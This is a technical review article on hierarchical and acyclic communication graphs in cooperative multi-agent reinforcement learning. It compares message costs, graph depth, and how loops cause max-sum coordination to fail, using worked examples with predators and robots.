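# Hierarchical and acyclic communication in cooperative multi-agent learning: effects on stability and scale

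## Teams that learn to act together, and what messages add

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to do one job together. The agents might be warehouse robots, traffic lights or the units on one side of a video game. Each agent sees only part of the situation, and all receive the same team reward. In many systems the agents also exchange messages before they act. The communication graph shows who may send messages to whom, with agents as points and permitted messages as links. Much recent research restricts this graph, for instance by sorting agents into groups under leaders, or by allowing only one-way links that never form a loop (a directed acyclic graph, or DAG). Researchers hope that these restrictions make learning steadier and more efficient.

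### One reward, many partial views

Researchers usually model the task as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). At each time step, the world is in some state s. Agent i gets an observation that shows part of s, adds it to its history τᵢ of past observations and actions, and chooses an action aᵢ. It chooses according to its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ), which gives a probability to every available action. The choices of all n agents form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), which determines how the state changes and what reward r(s, a) the team receives. The goal is to maximize the expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (below 1) makes later rewards count for less.

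To improve a policy, a learner needs to estimate how good states and actions are. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines these values for a single learner, and the definitions carry over to a team. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policies. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agents take joint action a in state s and then follow their current policies. A team that knew the Q-function of the best policy could take the highest-valued joint action in each state.

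The trouble is that a table of joint action values grows exponentially with the number of agents. In an example from *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019), eight agents with six actions each have 6⁸, or 1,679,616, joint actions. A ninth agent would multiply that by six. Many methods therefore split the joint value function into smaller functions. The simplest, VDN (value decomposition networks), adds up one utility per agent, so Q(s, a) ≈ f₁(a₁) + … + fₙ(aₙ). Each agent then maximizes its own term, and the eight agents need 48 values in total for each state. The widely used QMIX combines the utilities with a neural network, constrained so that raising one agent's utility never lowers the total.

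The shared reward also creates a credit assignment problem. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, describe two agents gathering resources on a grid. Agent A mistakenly walks away from a resource it sees, just as agent B picks up another one. The team earns +1, so A may learn that walking away is a good idea.

Most current algorithms handle these problems with centralized training and decentralized execution. During training, the algorithm may use the full state and every agent's observations and actions. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own information. Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* that training typically runs in a simulator, where the global information is available anyway. Some algorithms use this information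 to fit a split value function such as VDN's. Others use it to train a critic, a network that scores the agents' choices only during training. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* that centralized training does not make up for an agent's partial view during execution.

### Teammates who are still learning

A single agent in an environment with fixed rules can rely on its past experience, because the same action in the same state leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. In a team, experience becomes less reliable because teammates change their policies too, a problem called non-stationarity. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors, where paper is the best reply to a player who always plays rock. If that player's habits change, the best reply changes too, even though the rules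 stay the same.

The drift comes from changes in the part of the joint action that an agent cannot see. Given the full joint action, the rules that produce the next state and the reward stay the same throughout training. A critic that receives everyone's actions during training therefore has a much steadier learning problem than an agent that learns alone. The drift gets worse the less the agents know about one another's policies.

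Partners who explore can also lead a learner to a wrong answer and keep it there. This is easy to compute in a hunting game. *Deep Hierarchical Communication Graph in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, Wan and colleagues, uses a version in which eight predators chase eight prey on a 10×10 grid. Each predator sees the 5×5 patch around it and has five actions: up, down, left, right and catch. When two predators surround a prey and both choose catch, the team receives a reward of 10. When only one of them does, the team receives a penalty of 2 in one experiment and 5 in another.

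Early in training a teammate acts more or less at random, so it chooses catch with probability 0.2. Catching then earns the team 10 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 on average if the penalty for catching alone is 2, and 10 × 0.2 − 5 × 0.8 = −2 if it is 5. Moving earns −0.4 or −1 on average, because the team is also penalized when the teammate tries to catch alone. Catching therefore looks better than moving at penalty 2 and worse at penalty 5, though the best joint action earns 10 in both games. At penalty 5 an agent gains by catching only if its teammate catches more than a quarter of the time, which a random teammate does not. As each agent catches less often, catching becomes less attractive to its partner, and both end up leaving the prey alone.

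The literature knows this failure as relative overgeneralization. It occurs, in the definition that *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) takes from earlier work, when agents prefer a worse equilibrium to the best one because each agent's part in the worse one does better against arbitrary actions by the others. (An equilibrium here is a joint choice from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Two predators that both ignore the prey are in one, since a lone attempt would only cost the penalty.)

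More training does not fix this problem if the value function cannot represent the rewards. With a penalty of 5, two predators receive 10 if both catch, −5 if only the first does, −5 if only the second does, and 0 if neither does. A sum of one utility per agent that fits the other three outcomes must give −5 − 5 − 0 = −10 for the joint catch instead of 10, so no choice of utilities fits all four. A value function with an added term for the pair can represent the joint reward, which is the idea behind the coordination graphs that Böhmer and colleagues train.

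The arithmetic covers only a single step with both predators in position, and it depends on the game's rules. The game in *Deep Coordination Graphs* has a sixth action, standing still, so a teammate choosing uniformly catches one time in six, and the expected value of catching at penalty 2 is exactly 0. A penalty of 2 is therefore harsher there than in the five-action game, and results from the two papers at the same penalty are not directly comparable. Shi and Liu (2022), in *CURO*, found the same failure both in methods that split a value function and in methods that adjust policies directly. It is less clear how many tasks cause this failure. Böhmer and colleagues concluded that the standard StarCraft combat benchmark in all likelihood does not.

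### Observations and intentions

The first deep-learning systems for communication were designed to widen each agent's view. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduced CommNet, in which every agent broadcasts a vector of numbers and each receiver gets the average. The agents learn what to put in the vector along with their policies. *TarMAC* (2018) replaced the plain average with attention. Each sender attaches a key to its message, each receiver forms a query, and messages whose keys match the query better get more weight.

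What travels in these systems is, in essence, what the sender has seen. Such observation messages deal with partial views. If one predator spots a prey, a teammate outside its range can learn where to go. Liu and colleagues object that methods of this kind can represent only the same policies and value functions as methods without communication. That is too strong if taken literally, because an agent with more information can react to more. The objection holds for the structure of the choice. Agents in this setting act simultaneously, so even if everyone shares everything and the whole team knows the joint observation o, each agent still draws its action separately:

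π(a | o) = π₁(a₁ | o) × π₂(a₂ | o) × … × πₙ(aₙ | o)

Nothing on the right lets a₂ depend on a₁. An intention message changes that. It tells the receiver which action the sender is about to take, and the receiver can condition on it:

π(a | o) = π₁(a₁ | o) × π₂(a₂ | o, a₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | o, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

By the chain rule of probability, this second form can express any joint distribution over actions. Suppose that in the hunting game two predators beside a prey are undecided and each catches half the time. If they choose separately, both catch a quarter of the time and exactly one catches half the time, so with a penalty of 5 the team expects 2.5 − 2.5 = 0. If the first predator announces its choice and the second catches exactly when the first does, they catch together half the time and never alone, so the team expects 5. The team is no longer penalized when the first predator experiments,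 and the second learns what a joint catch is worth.

A fully trained team may not need messages to coordinate. Böhmer and colleagues observe that separate utilities can represent any deterministic joint policy, and therefore at least one optimal one. For example, two predators that always catch when both are in place need no announcement. Such a policy is hard to learn, however, while teammates are exploring. Coordination is also hard when several joint actions are equally good, as when two predators must choose the same one of two prey. Ding, Su and colleagues (2022) explain in *Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making via Communication* that agents may break such ties differently if they do so independently.

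Agents can share observations without waiting for one another, but sharing intentions can create a circular dependency. If two agents each want to know the other's action before choosing their own, neither can start. Some earlier methods had agents exchange predictions of their own future behavior, but Ding and colleagues argue that circular dependencies can make these predictions inaccurate. In their method, agents decide in order within each time step, and each sends its actual action to those that have not yet decided. The environment still executes all the actions at once. The order has to be chosen, and a DAG can represent it.

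Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 29 publications and found that no method is best for every problem and that the right choice depends heavily on the task. Wittner also found that researchers mostly report reward or speed of learning and rarely measure bandwidth, memory or running time in a standard way, and that most methods assume messages arrive instantly and intact. Of the eleven graph-based methods whose test conditions Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues tabulate, none was tested with more than 60 agents, seven were tested with 20 or fewer, and only one was tested with lost messages.

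### Three meanings of stability

Papers in this area often promise stability or convergence, and they do not all mean the same property.

Message stability concerns a single time step. In some methods, agents exchange messages over several rounds before they act. In each round, agents send messages that the receivers can use once the round ends. The procedure is stable if the messages stop changing and the agents arrive at an answer. Böhmer and colleagues use message passing to find the best joint action, and theory guarantees that their procedure is stable only on graphs without loops.

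Learning stability concerns whether the policies converge over the course of training, and to what kind of solution. Policies can converge to a bad solution, as when two predators both learn to ignore the prey. Ding and colleagues prove that when agents decide one after another and also update their policies in turn, the joint policy never gets worse and does converge, whatever the order. They also show that the order affects how good the final policy is.

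A method has run-to-run stability if repeated training runs reach similar results and none collapses. Because training starts from random network weights and explores at random, researchers repeat it with different random seeds and compare the results. The evidence often comes from only a few runs. Liu and colleagues, for example, base each learning curve on five.

Liu and colleagues write that an acyclic graph guarantees convergence, but this guarantee only covers messages reaching a fixed point after a finite number of steps. It does not guarantee that policies converge or that results are consistent across random seeds. One of the graphs Böhmer and colleagues tried was a line of agents, which has no loops, so its messages are certain to settle. Even so, some runs came close to the best possible score while others scored nothing.

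## Star, tree, hierarchy and directed acyclic graph, and what each costs

A line of agents has no loops under any definition, but other shapes are harder to classify because the definition of a loop depends on whether links have a direction, and researchers use words such as "tree" and "hierarchical" for quite different arrangements. The shape also determines how many messages the agents send, how many rounds they wait and how much traffic the busiest agent handles.

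### Six shapes and their names

Below, n is the number of agents, and i → j means agent i may send messages to agent j. A two-way channel counts as two links.

- In a fully connected graph, every agent has a link to every other agent, which makes n(n − 1) links.
- In a star, one agent (the hub) has a two-way channel to each of the others, who have no channels among themselves. That makes 2(n − 1) links.
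- In a tree, exactly one route runs between any two agents. A tree therefore has n − 1 channels, since one fewer would cut somebody off and one more would open a second route. Stars and lines are both trees.
- In a neighbor graph, each agent has links only to agents close to it, either everyone within a set distance or the K nearest. Such links can be one-sided, because an agent's nearest neighbor may itself have closer neighbors.
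- In a grouped hierarchy, each agent belongs to a group with one leader. Followers have a two-way channel to their own leader, and all the leaders have two-way channels to one another.
- In a DAG, links run one way and no path leads back to its start.

A graph is a DAG exactly when its agents can be listed so that every link points from an earlier agent to a later one. Such a list is called a topological order, and a DAG can have several. If one exists, every path moves forward along the list and cannot return to its start. Conversely, a graph without loops always has an agent with no incoming links, because otherwise walking backward along the links would eventually revisit an agent. Listing that agent first, removing it from the graph and repeating with the rest produces a topological order.

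The skeleton of a directed graph is the same graph without arrowheads, so a two-way channel becomes a single line. The depth of a directed acyclic graph (DAG) is the number of links on its longest directed path.

Published work does not always follow these definitions. *Learning Structured Communication for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) sorts earlier methods into fully connected, star, tree and neighbor patterns, and proposes the grouped hierarchy as a new one. It uses "tree" to describe ATOC, a 2018 method in which agents form overlapping groups that communicate one after another and pass information through their shared members. Two agents in the same group can be connected by many routes, so ATOC is not a tree in the sense defined above.

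CommNet averages the vectors that agents broadcast. Sheng and colleagues call it a star with a virtual central agent, while Wittner calls it fully connected. Both descriptions fit, because either a central point or each receiver can compute the average, but using a central point takes far fewer messages. With 64 agents, sending every vector to every other agent takes 4,032 messages, while passing them through a central point outside the team takes 64 in and 64 out.

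"Hierarchical" is used even more loosely. Zhao, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *HiComm*, point out that Sheng and colleagues put the hierarchy into the graph by electing leaders, while Liu and colleagues put it into the order of the messages. Liu and colleagues' "hierarchical communication graph" is a learned DAG without groups or leaders. Elsewhere the word refers to managers who set goals for workers. In *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Alippi and Cini, 2025), the managers are abstract points in the graph, and only the workers at the bottom are agents. A real deployment would still have to run a manager's computations on some machine, which would also carry the manager's traffic.

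### Reading depth off a matrix

The adjacency matrix A of a graph has one row and one column per agent, with a 1 in row i and column j if i → j, and a 0 otherwise. Multiplying A by itself counts paths. The entry in row i and column j of Aᵐ is the number of paths with exactly m links from i to j. In a DAG no path has more than n − 1 links, so some power of A contains only zeros. If k is the smallest such power, the graph has a path of k − 1 links but none of k, and its depth is

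d = k − 1.

Zhang and colleagues use this rule to find how many rounds a communication graph needs. The rule also works as a test for loops. If a graph has a loop, a path can go around it any number of times, so no power of A is zero.

Take four agents with the links 1 → 2, 1 → 3, 2 → 4 and 3 → 4, a shape known as a diamond:

```
      0 1 1 0          0 0 0 2          0 0 0 0
A  =  0 0 0 1    A² =  0 0 0 0    A³ =  0 0 0 0
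      0 0 0 1          0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0
      0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0
```

The 2 in the corner of A² counts the two-link paths from agent 1 to agent 4, one through agent 2 and one through agent 3. No path has three links, so k = 3 and the depth is 2. In the first round agent 1 sends to agents 2 and 3, and in the second round those two agents send to agent 4.

Adding the link 1 → 4 to the diamond leaves the depth at 2, because the new path is shorter than the existing ones. Adding 2 → 3 instead creates the path 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, which raises the depth to 3 and requires an extra round. A³ then has a 1 in the corner, and A⁴ is the first power with only zeros.

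Depth is easy to confuse with diameter. *Exponential Topology-enabled Scalable Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a graph's diameter as the largest shortest-path distance between any two agents, and its size as the number of links. Diameter measures how fast information can spread, whereas depth follows the longest path and measures how long agents may have to wait for one another. If four agents are connected by all six possible forward links, agent 1 reaches every other agent in one step, but the depth is 3. If each agent announces its chosen action, agent 4 must wait for agent 3, which waits for agent 2, which waits for agent 1. If the agents only report what they see, none of them has to wait, and all six messages can go out in a single round. Zhang and colleagues describe depth as the number of steps a message needs to reach every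 reachable agent, which overstates the time in a dense graph like this one.

### Cases that test the definitions

A star's skeleton has no loops, but if its channels are two-way, its directed graph has a loop between the hub and each agent. Liu and colleagues list the star, along with a closed ring and a random graph, among the graphs with cycles in their experiments, which is correct only in the directed sense. In the message-passing search for a joint action, what matters is whether the skeleton has loops. A star in which messages travel only to the hub, or only from it, is a DAG of depth 1. The star's main weakness is the traffic at its hub, which a test for loops does not detect.

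The diamond is the opposite case. Its arrows never lead back to their start, but its skeleton contains the loop 1–2–4–3–1, so an acyclic graph need not be a tree. Because of this loop, agent 1's message can reach agent 4 twice. If agents 2 and 3 both pass on agent 1's report of nearby prey, agent 4 could mistake one sighting for two independent ones. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, argue that extra links of this sort help mainly if they make the message more reliable or bring in an independent check. They also observe that a connected one-way network always contains a tree that carries every starting agent's information to the output, so any further links add to that tree.

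In a grouped hierarchy, followers send messages to their leaders, leaders exchange what they have gathered, and leaders send the result back to their followers. The graph over agents is not a DAG, because it contains the loop follower → leader → follower and further loops among the leaders. The exchange still ends, because the schedule stops after three rounds. If we draw a separate copy of each agent before the first round and after each of the three, every message runs from an earlier copy to a later one, and the enlarged graph is a DAG of depth 3. The same construction works for any graph with a fixed number of rounds, including a ring, so we can infer little about the graph itself from the fact that an exchange ends. The grouped hierarchy lacks an order in which agents can commit to actions, because a leader cannot wait for a follower's final choice while the follower waits for the leader's.

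In an auto-regressive team, agents decide one after another and each sees all earlier actions. This gives the densest possible DAG, with a link from the earlier to the later agent in every pair, or n(n − 1)/2 links in total. Any additional link would have to point backward and would create a directed loop. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) characterizes this case by its skeleton, the graph left after erasing the arrowheads, which is the complete graph. Because every pair is connected, the skeleton has as many loops as a graph of its size can have. With four agents, it already contains seven (four triangles and three squares).

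*Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares this graph with two sparser ones. The first has no links, so its agents choose independently. The second is a line in which agent 1 links only to agent 2, agent 2 only to agent 3, and so on. The line needs n − 1 links instead of n(n − 1)/2, but its depth is still n − 1, so it reduces the number of messages without reducing the waiting time. It also loses information, because agent 4 learns agent 3's choice directly but learns agent 1's only if agents 2 and 3 pass it on.

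### Messages, rounds and load

Sheng and colleagues compare their patterns by three quantities. N_msg is the number of messages the team exchanges, N_step is the number of communication steps before the agents act, and N_b-r is the largest number of messages any agent must send or receive. As before, n is the number of agents, k is the number of groups and b is the number of agents in the largest group. O(n²) means a quantity grows no faster than n², ignoring constant factors.

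| | Fully connected | Star | "Tree" (groups in turn) | Neighbor | Grouped hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N_msg | O(n²) | O(n) | O(kb²) | O(kb²) | O(k² + kb) |
| N_step | O(1) | O(1) | O(b) | O(1) | O(1) |
| N_b-r | O(n) | O(n) | O(b) | O(b) | O(b + k) |

The entries for the grouped hierarchy follow from the three rounds. At most b followers in each of k groups send their leader one message and receive one back, which gives kb, and every leader writes to every other leader, which gives k². A leader handles about b messages from its group and k from other leaders. The O(b) steps for groups that talk in turn are harder to explain, since k groups speaking one after another should take about k turns, and Sheng and colleagues give no derivation.

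Growth rates leave out constant factors, so the next table gives counts for a team of 64 agents making one decision each. Load is the total number of messages the busiest agent sends and receives. The tree is binary, with reports going up to the root and a summary coming back down. In the neighbor graph, each agent receives messages from seven others.

| 64 agents | Messages | Rounds | Load | Whose information arrives |
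|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4,032 | 1 | 126 | everyone's, directly |
| Star, in and out | 126 | 2 | 126 | everyone's, summarized by the hub |
| Binary tree, up and down | 126 | 12 | 6 | everyone's, summarized repeatedly |
| Neighbor graph | 448 | 1 | about 14 | that of seven neighbors |
| Eight groups of eight | 168 | 3 | 28 | everyone's, summarized by leaders |
| Densest DAG | 2,016 | up to 63 | 63 | that of earlier agents |
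| Line, one way | 63 | 63 | 2 | that of the agent before, unless passed on |

A fully connected network of 64 agents has 64 × 63 = 4,032 directed links. The densest DAG has half as many, 2,016, with one link per pair. It needs 63 rounds if the messages announce actions, but only one if they carry only observations. In a hierarchy with eight groups of eight, the 56 followers each send one message to their leader, the eight leaders each send one to the other seven, and the leaders send 56 messages back to their followers, for a total of 168.

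A grouped hierarchy therefore sends 24 times fewer messages than a fully connected graph. It sends 42 more messages than a star and takes one more round, but its busiest agent handles 28 messages instead of 126. With n agents in k equal groups, the total is 2(n − k) + k(k − 1) messages, which is smallest for one or two groups. A leader's load is 2(n/k − 1) + 2(k − 1), which is smallest when k is the square root of n, or eight groups for 64 agents. Four groups would reduce the total to 132 messages and 16 groups would increase it to 336, but both would raise each leader's load to 36.

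The formula assumes equal groups, which agents may not form in practice. Sheng and colleagues let agents elect leaders according to learned weights and positions. They show one moment from a battle game that began with 64 agents, when only three were leaders. Three leaders for a team of 64 would mean 128 messages per decision, and a leader with 21 followers would handle 46 of them. The formula also leaves out the election, in which each agent broadcasts its weight to all its neighbors. With seven neighbors each, that adds 448 messages, more than the 168 in the exchange itself, although each carries only a number from 0 to 2.

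The number of messages also depends on how a broadcast is counted. Sheng and colleagues count messages between pairs of agents, and Zhang and colleagues likewise count a broadcast to n agents as n messages. On a shared radio channel, where one transmission reaches everyone in range, the fully connected graph would need only 64 transmissions, but each agent would still have to process 63 incoming messages.

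### Paying for fewer links

Dropping links reduces the number of messages, but information may arrive late because it has to travel through intermediaries, arrive only as a summary, or never arrive. In the neighbor graph above, one round brings in seven agents' observations. Two rounds bring in at most 7 + 49 = 56, so no agent can hear from all 63 others in that time, and the number is usually far lower because neighbors share neighbors. Li and colleagues illustrate the delay with 256 agents. For each family of graphs they drew, cutting the links from 2,048 to 256 typically slowed the spread of a message, though the slowdown was much smaller for some sparse graphs with loops than for others.

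*A Privacy-Preserving and Trustable Multi-agent Learning Framework* (2021) reports the same trade-off between bandwidth and time for agents that pool updates to a shared model. With K agents, one training round takes a single parallel exchange in a star, about log K exchanges in a tree and K in a chain. The tree and chain take longer but need less bandwidth.

How much information agents must give up to reduce depth depends on which links are removed. Suppose the 64 agents of the densest DAG form eight layers of eight, and agents in the same layer no longer see one another's actions. This removes 224 of the 2,016 links, a ninth of the total, and reduces the depth from 63 to 7. By contrast, the line removes 1,953 links and leaves the depth at 63. Some links carry no useful information. Liu and colleagues describe a warehouse in which two agents push light boxes in separate rooms while four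 others must move a heavy box together. An auto-regressive order over all six agents has 15 links and a depth of 5. Only the six links within the group of four can matter, and keeping just those reduces the depth to 3 without losing useful information.

Zhang and colleagues measured message count and completion time in a hunting game with five agents. Their learned DAG had depth 2 and used 97.86 messages over an average of 16.31 time steps. That is six messages per step, compared with ten for the densest DAG and 20 for the fully connected graph. MAGIC, an earlier method that learns whom to address through attention, finished the hunt in 13.51 steps but used 331.02 messages. In a second game, where agents had different roles, the learned DAG used fewer messages than MAGIC and also finished faster, in 20.43 steps against 38.76, so a sparse graph does not always slow the team down.

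Round counts are accurate only if each link is a channel the agents really have. *Execution Order Matters in Greedy Algorithms with Limited Information* (2021) gives an example where this condition fails. Six agents stand in a line and decide one after another, each needing the actions of all earlier ones, and a message takes one time step to pass between neighbors. If they decide in order along the line, the last agent can act after five steps. In a badly chosen order, with agents numbered by when they decide, a message from agent 1 to agent 2 has to pass through agents 6 and 4, and the total is 3 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 17 steps. The dependency graph is the same in both cases, with depth 5.

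Liu, Kong and Pei give a simple model of information loss, intended mainly for teams of language models. Each agent estimates the same number with an average squared error v, every transmission adds an error s, and a receiving agent averages what it gets. If the agents' errors are independent, a star of N agents ends with an error of (v + s)/N at the hub. A chain that only passes one estimate along L steps ends with an error of v + Ls. In a tree where each receiver averages b messages, every level changes an error e to (e + s)/b.

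With v = 1, s = 0.1 and 64 estimates to combine, the star reaches an error of 0.017. A tree with two levels of eight reaches 0.030, because its messages pick up noise twice. Passing one estimate along 63 steps gives an error of 7.3, which is worse than not communicating. The star has the lowest error as long as its hub can read all 64 messages. If the hub can read only eight, the star can combine only eight estimates and its error rises to 0.14. The tree still reaches 0.030, because none of its members reads more than eight messages.

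## Why loops can spoil a joint choice of action

Removing links saves messages and lightens the load on the busiest agent. Where links form a loop, they can also worsen the team's decision. In some methods, agents choose a joint action by passing payoff estimates back and forth. An estimate can then travel around the loop and return to its sender looking like new information.

### Splitting the team's value into pairs

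These methods start from a coordination graph, a framework that Carlos Guestrin and co-workers introduced in the early 2000s. It is an undirected graph with agents as points, and a link joins two agents whose actions need to fit together. The team's value for a joint action is a sum of terms for single agents and terms for linked pairs:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ fᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

The first sum runs over all agents and the second over all links. Every term also depends on the state s, or on what the agents have seen of it. With no links, only the first sum remains and the formula reduces to VDN's. Each link adds a small table of payoffs for the joint actions of its two agents, which VDN lacks in the hunting game.

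Linking every pair of agents keeps the tables small. For eight agents with six actions each, it adds 28 × 36 = 1,008 values to VDN's 48, compared with nearly 1.7 million joint actions. Böhmer and colleagues link every pair by default and train one shared neural network to produce all the pair payoffs.

In a coordination graph, unlike the communication graphs discussed so far, links stand for payoffs. Agents do send messages along them, but in both directions.

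The hard part is finding the joint action with the highest sum. Under VDN, each agent maximizes its own term. But in a coordination graph, agent 2's action may affect its payoffs with both agent 1 and agent 3, and the best action for one pair may be wrong for the other.

### Max-sum on a line of three agents

Most methods search for the best joint action with max-sum, also known as max-plus. In each round, every agent i sends each neighbor j a short table with one number for every action j might take:

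μᵢⱼ(aⱼ) = max over aᵢ of [ fᵢ(aᵢ) + fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) + Σₖ μₖᵢ(aᵢ) ]

The sum covers the messages that i received from its other neighbors k in the previous round. It leaves out j's own message, so that j does not get its own payoffs back. The table gives the most that i, and the agents behind it, can contribute for each choice j might make. After the last round, each agent adds its own term to the messages it has received,

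gᵢ(aᵢ) = fᵢ(aᵢ) + Σⱼ μⱼᵢ(aᵢ),

and takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose three robots must each take the left or right corridor. The team earns 3 points if robots 1 and 2 take different corridors, 3 if robots 2 and 3 do, and 1 if robot 1 goes left. The coordination graph is the line 1–2–3, and the best joint action is left, right, left, worth 3 + 3 + 1 = 7.

In round 1 the two end robots send their final messages. If robot 2 goes left, robot 1 does best by going right, for a value of 3. If robot 2 goes right, robot 1 does best by going left, for 3 + 1 = 4. So robot 1 sends (3, 4), where the first number is the value if robot 2 goes left. Robot 3 has no bonus and sends (3, 3).

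In round 2 robot 2 uses what it has heard. If robot 3 goes left, robot 2 does best by going right, which earns 3 from that link and 4 from robot 1's side, or 7. If robot 3 goes right, robot 2 goes left for 3 + 3 = 6. It sends robot 3 the message (7, 6). To robot 1 it sends (6, 6), computed from robot 3's message alone. The totals are then:

| | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 0 + 6 = 6 | left |
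| Robot 2 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 | right |
| Robot 3 | 7 | 6 | left |

Each total is the value of the best joint action in which that robot takes that corridor. If robot 1 goes right, the team can still earn 6 by choosing right, left, right. So each robot can pick the corridor with its highest total, and the three choices will be consistent with one another.

Agents linked in a tree can always find the best joint action by passing messages. Removing an agent from a tree separates its neighbors into branches that share no links, so each message the agent receives covers different payoffs, and adding the messages counts every payoff once. The agents need as many rounds as there are links on the longest route between two of them. If several joint actions are equally good, the agents must also break the tie by announcing their choices in order.

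### Closing the triangle

Now suppose robots 1 and 3 also get in each other's way, and earn 2 if they take different corridors. Two corridors cannot separate three robots, so the team has to give up one of the three pair payoffs. It should give up the smallest one. Left, right, left is still worth 7, and every other joint action is worth 6 or less. The new link leaves the right answer unchanged, but max-sum no longer finds it. With all robots sending at once and all messages starting at zero, the totals develop as follows, with the value for left first:

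| Round | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 5 | 6, 7 | 5, 6 | left, right, right (worth 6) |
| 2 | 12, 11 | 11, 11 | 12, 12 | left, tie, tie |
| 3 | 17, 18 | 17, 17 | 17, 17 | right, tie, tie |
| 4 | 22, 23 | 24, 23 | 23, 22 | right, left, left (worth 5) |
| 5 | 28, 29 | 28, 28 | 29, 29 | right, tie, tie |
| 6 | 35, 34 | 34, 34 | 34, 34 | left, tie, tie |

Robot 1 switches to right in round 3 because its own bonus for left comes back to it as messages favoring right. In round 1, robot 1's preference for left makes right look better to robot 2 by 1. In round 2, robot 2 passes this on, and left looks better to robot 3. In round 3, robot 3 sends robot 1 a message that favors right by 1. The same chain runs the other way around the triangle, so robot 1 receives two such messages, which together outweigh its bonus. Leaving out j's own message stops a payoff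 from returning directly along the same link, but not from returning by another route.

The totals also become meaningless, reaching around 34 by round 6 although no joint action is worth more than 7. Every message then has a value of 17 for left and 17 for right, which is two laps of 3 + 3 + 2 plus one bonus. A full lap earns 8 only if all three pairs take different corridors, and the sum reaches that figure by counting robot 1 as going left on one lap and right on the next. Equal values express no preference, just like the zeros at the start, so rounds 7 to 12 repeat the preferences of rounds 1 to 6. In every round robots 2 and 3 have identical preferences, but the best joint action needs them to choose differently, so the team can find it only through a lucky tie-break.

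Loops cause harm when the payoffs around them conflict. If the three pairs instead earned their payoffs for taking the same corridor, the bonus would return as support for left, and counting it again would only exaggerate the advantage of the correct choice.

One remedy, used by Böhmer and colleagues, is to subtract the average from each message before sending it, which keeps the numbers small and often helps the messages settle. This doesn't help in the triangle, because subtracting the same amount from left and right leaves every preference unchanged. Another remedy is damping, which mixes each new message with the previous one. If each message is 70% new and 30% old, the swings in the triangle die out, but the messages settle where every robot is indifferent between left and right, so they don't identify the best joint action. If each robot then chose by coin flip, the team would earn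 4.5 on average.

In *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation*, Kok and Vlassis (2006) added a step in which the team occasionally computes the actual value of its current joint action and stores the best one found so far. In a distributed team, the agents fix a tree that connects them all in advance, then add up the value along it.

Variable elimination is an exact alternative. In the triangle, robot 3 first works out the highest payoff it can get for each combination of the other two robots' actions, which is 5 if they take the same corridor and 3 if they do not. Robots 1 and 2 add this to their own payoffs and get 6 for left-left, 7 for left-right, 6 for right-left and 5 for right-right. They choose left-right, and robot 3 then goes left. However, robot 3 must list combinations of actions instead of single actions, and in dense graphs these lists grow exponentially.

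Kok and Vlassis compared variable elimination with max-sum on 15 agents, using 100 random graphs for each number of links from 8 to 37. With five actions per agent and about five neighbors each, variable elimination took 23.8 seconds on average, while 100 rounds of max-sum took about 10 milliseconds. With ten actions per agent, variable elimination ran out of memory on 466 of the 700 densest graphs. Max-sum came close to the best joint action within a few rounds when agents had fewer than two neighbors on average. It did worse as graphs became denser, and single runs often swung between good and bad joint actions. The version of max-sum with memory found near-optimal joint actions at every density tested, but needed more rounds on denser graphs.

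### What theory promises, and what it rules out

Judea Pearl showed in 1988 that messages of this kind settle on a tree after finitely many rounds. Kok and Vlassis, summarizing later work by Martin Wainwright and colleagues, report that graphs with loops also have a set of messages that would no longer change, but that no known algorithm was certain to reach it. There are bounds on how far the result can be from the best, but only if the messages settle.

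*Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) suggests that replacing max-sum with a better algorithm is unlikely to guarantee good joint actions on dense graphs. If a graph's skeleton has no loops, an algorithm can find the exact best joint action in time polynomial in the number of agents and the number of actions, A. On a complete graph, guaranteeing even a share of the best value on the order of log A / √A is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P equals NP. That share shrinks toward zero as A grows.

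The proof translates a known hard problem into a coordination graph. The problem is to assign each variable one of A values so that as many constraints on pairs of variables as possible are satisfied. Each variable becomes an agent, its values become the agent's actions, and each constraint becomes a link that gives a reward of 1 if the two actions satisfy it and 0 otherwise. An algorithm that always came within the stated share could distinguish problems where almost all constraints can be satisfied from those where only a tiny fraction can, which earlier work had shown to be NP-hard.

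This worst-case result applies when A is large enough and includes an unspecified constant, so it gives no figure for games with two or three actions. But solving the problem exactly is already hard with two actions, because a team whose linked agents are rewarded for choosing differently faces the max-cut problem. The three robots' problem is a small instance of it.

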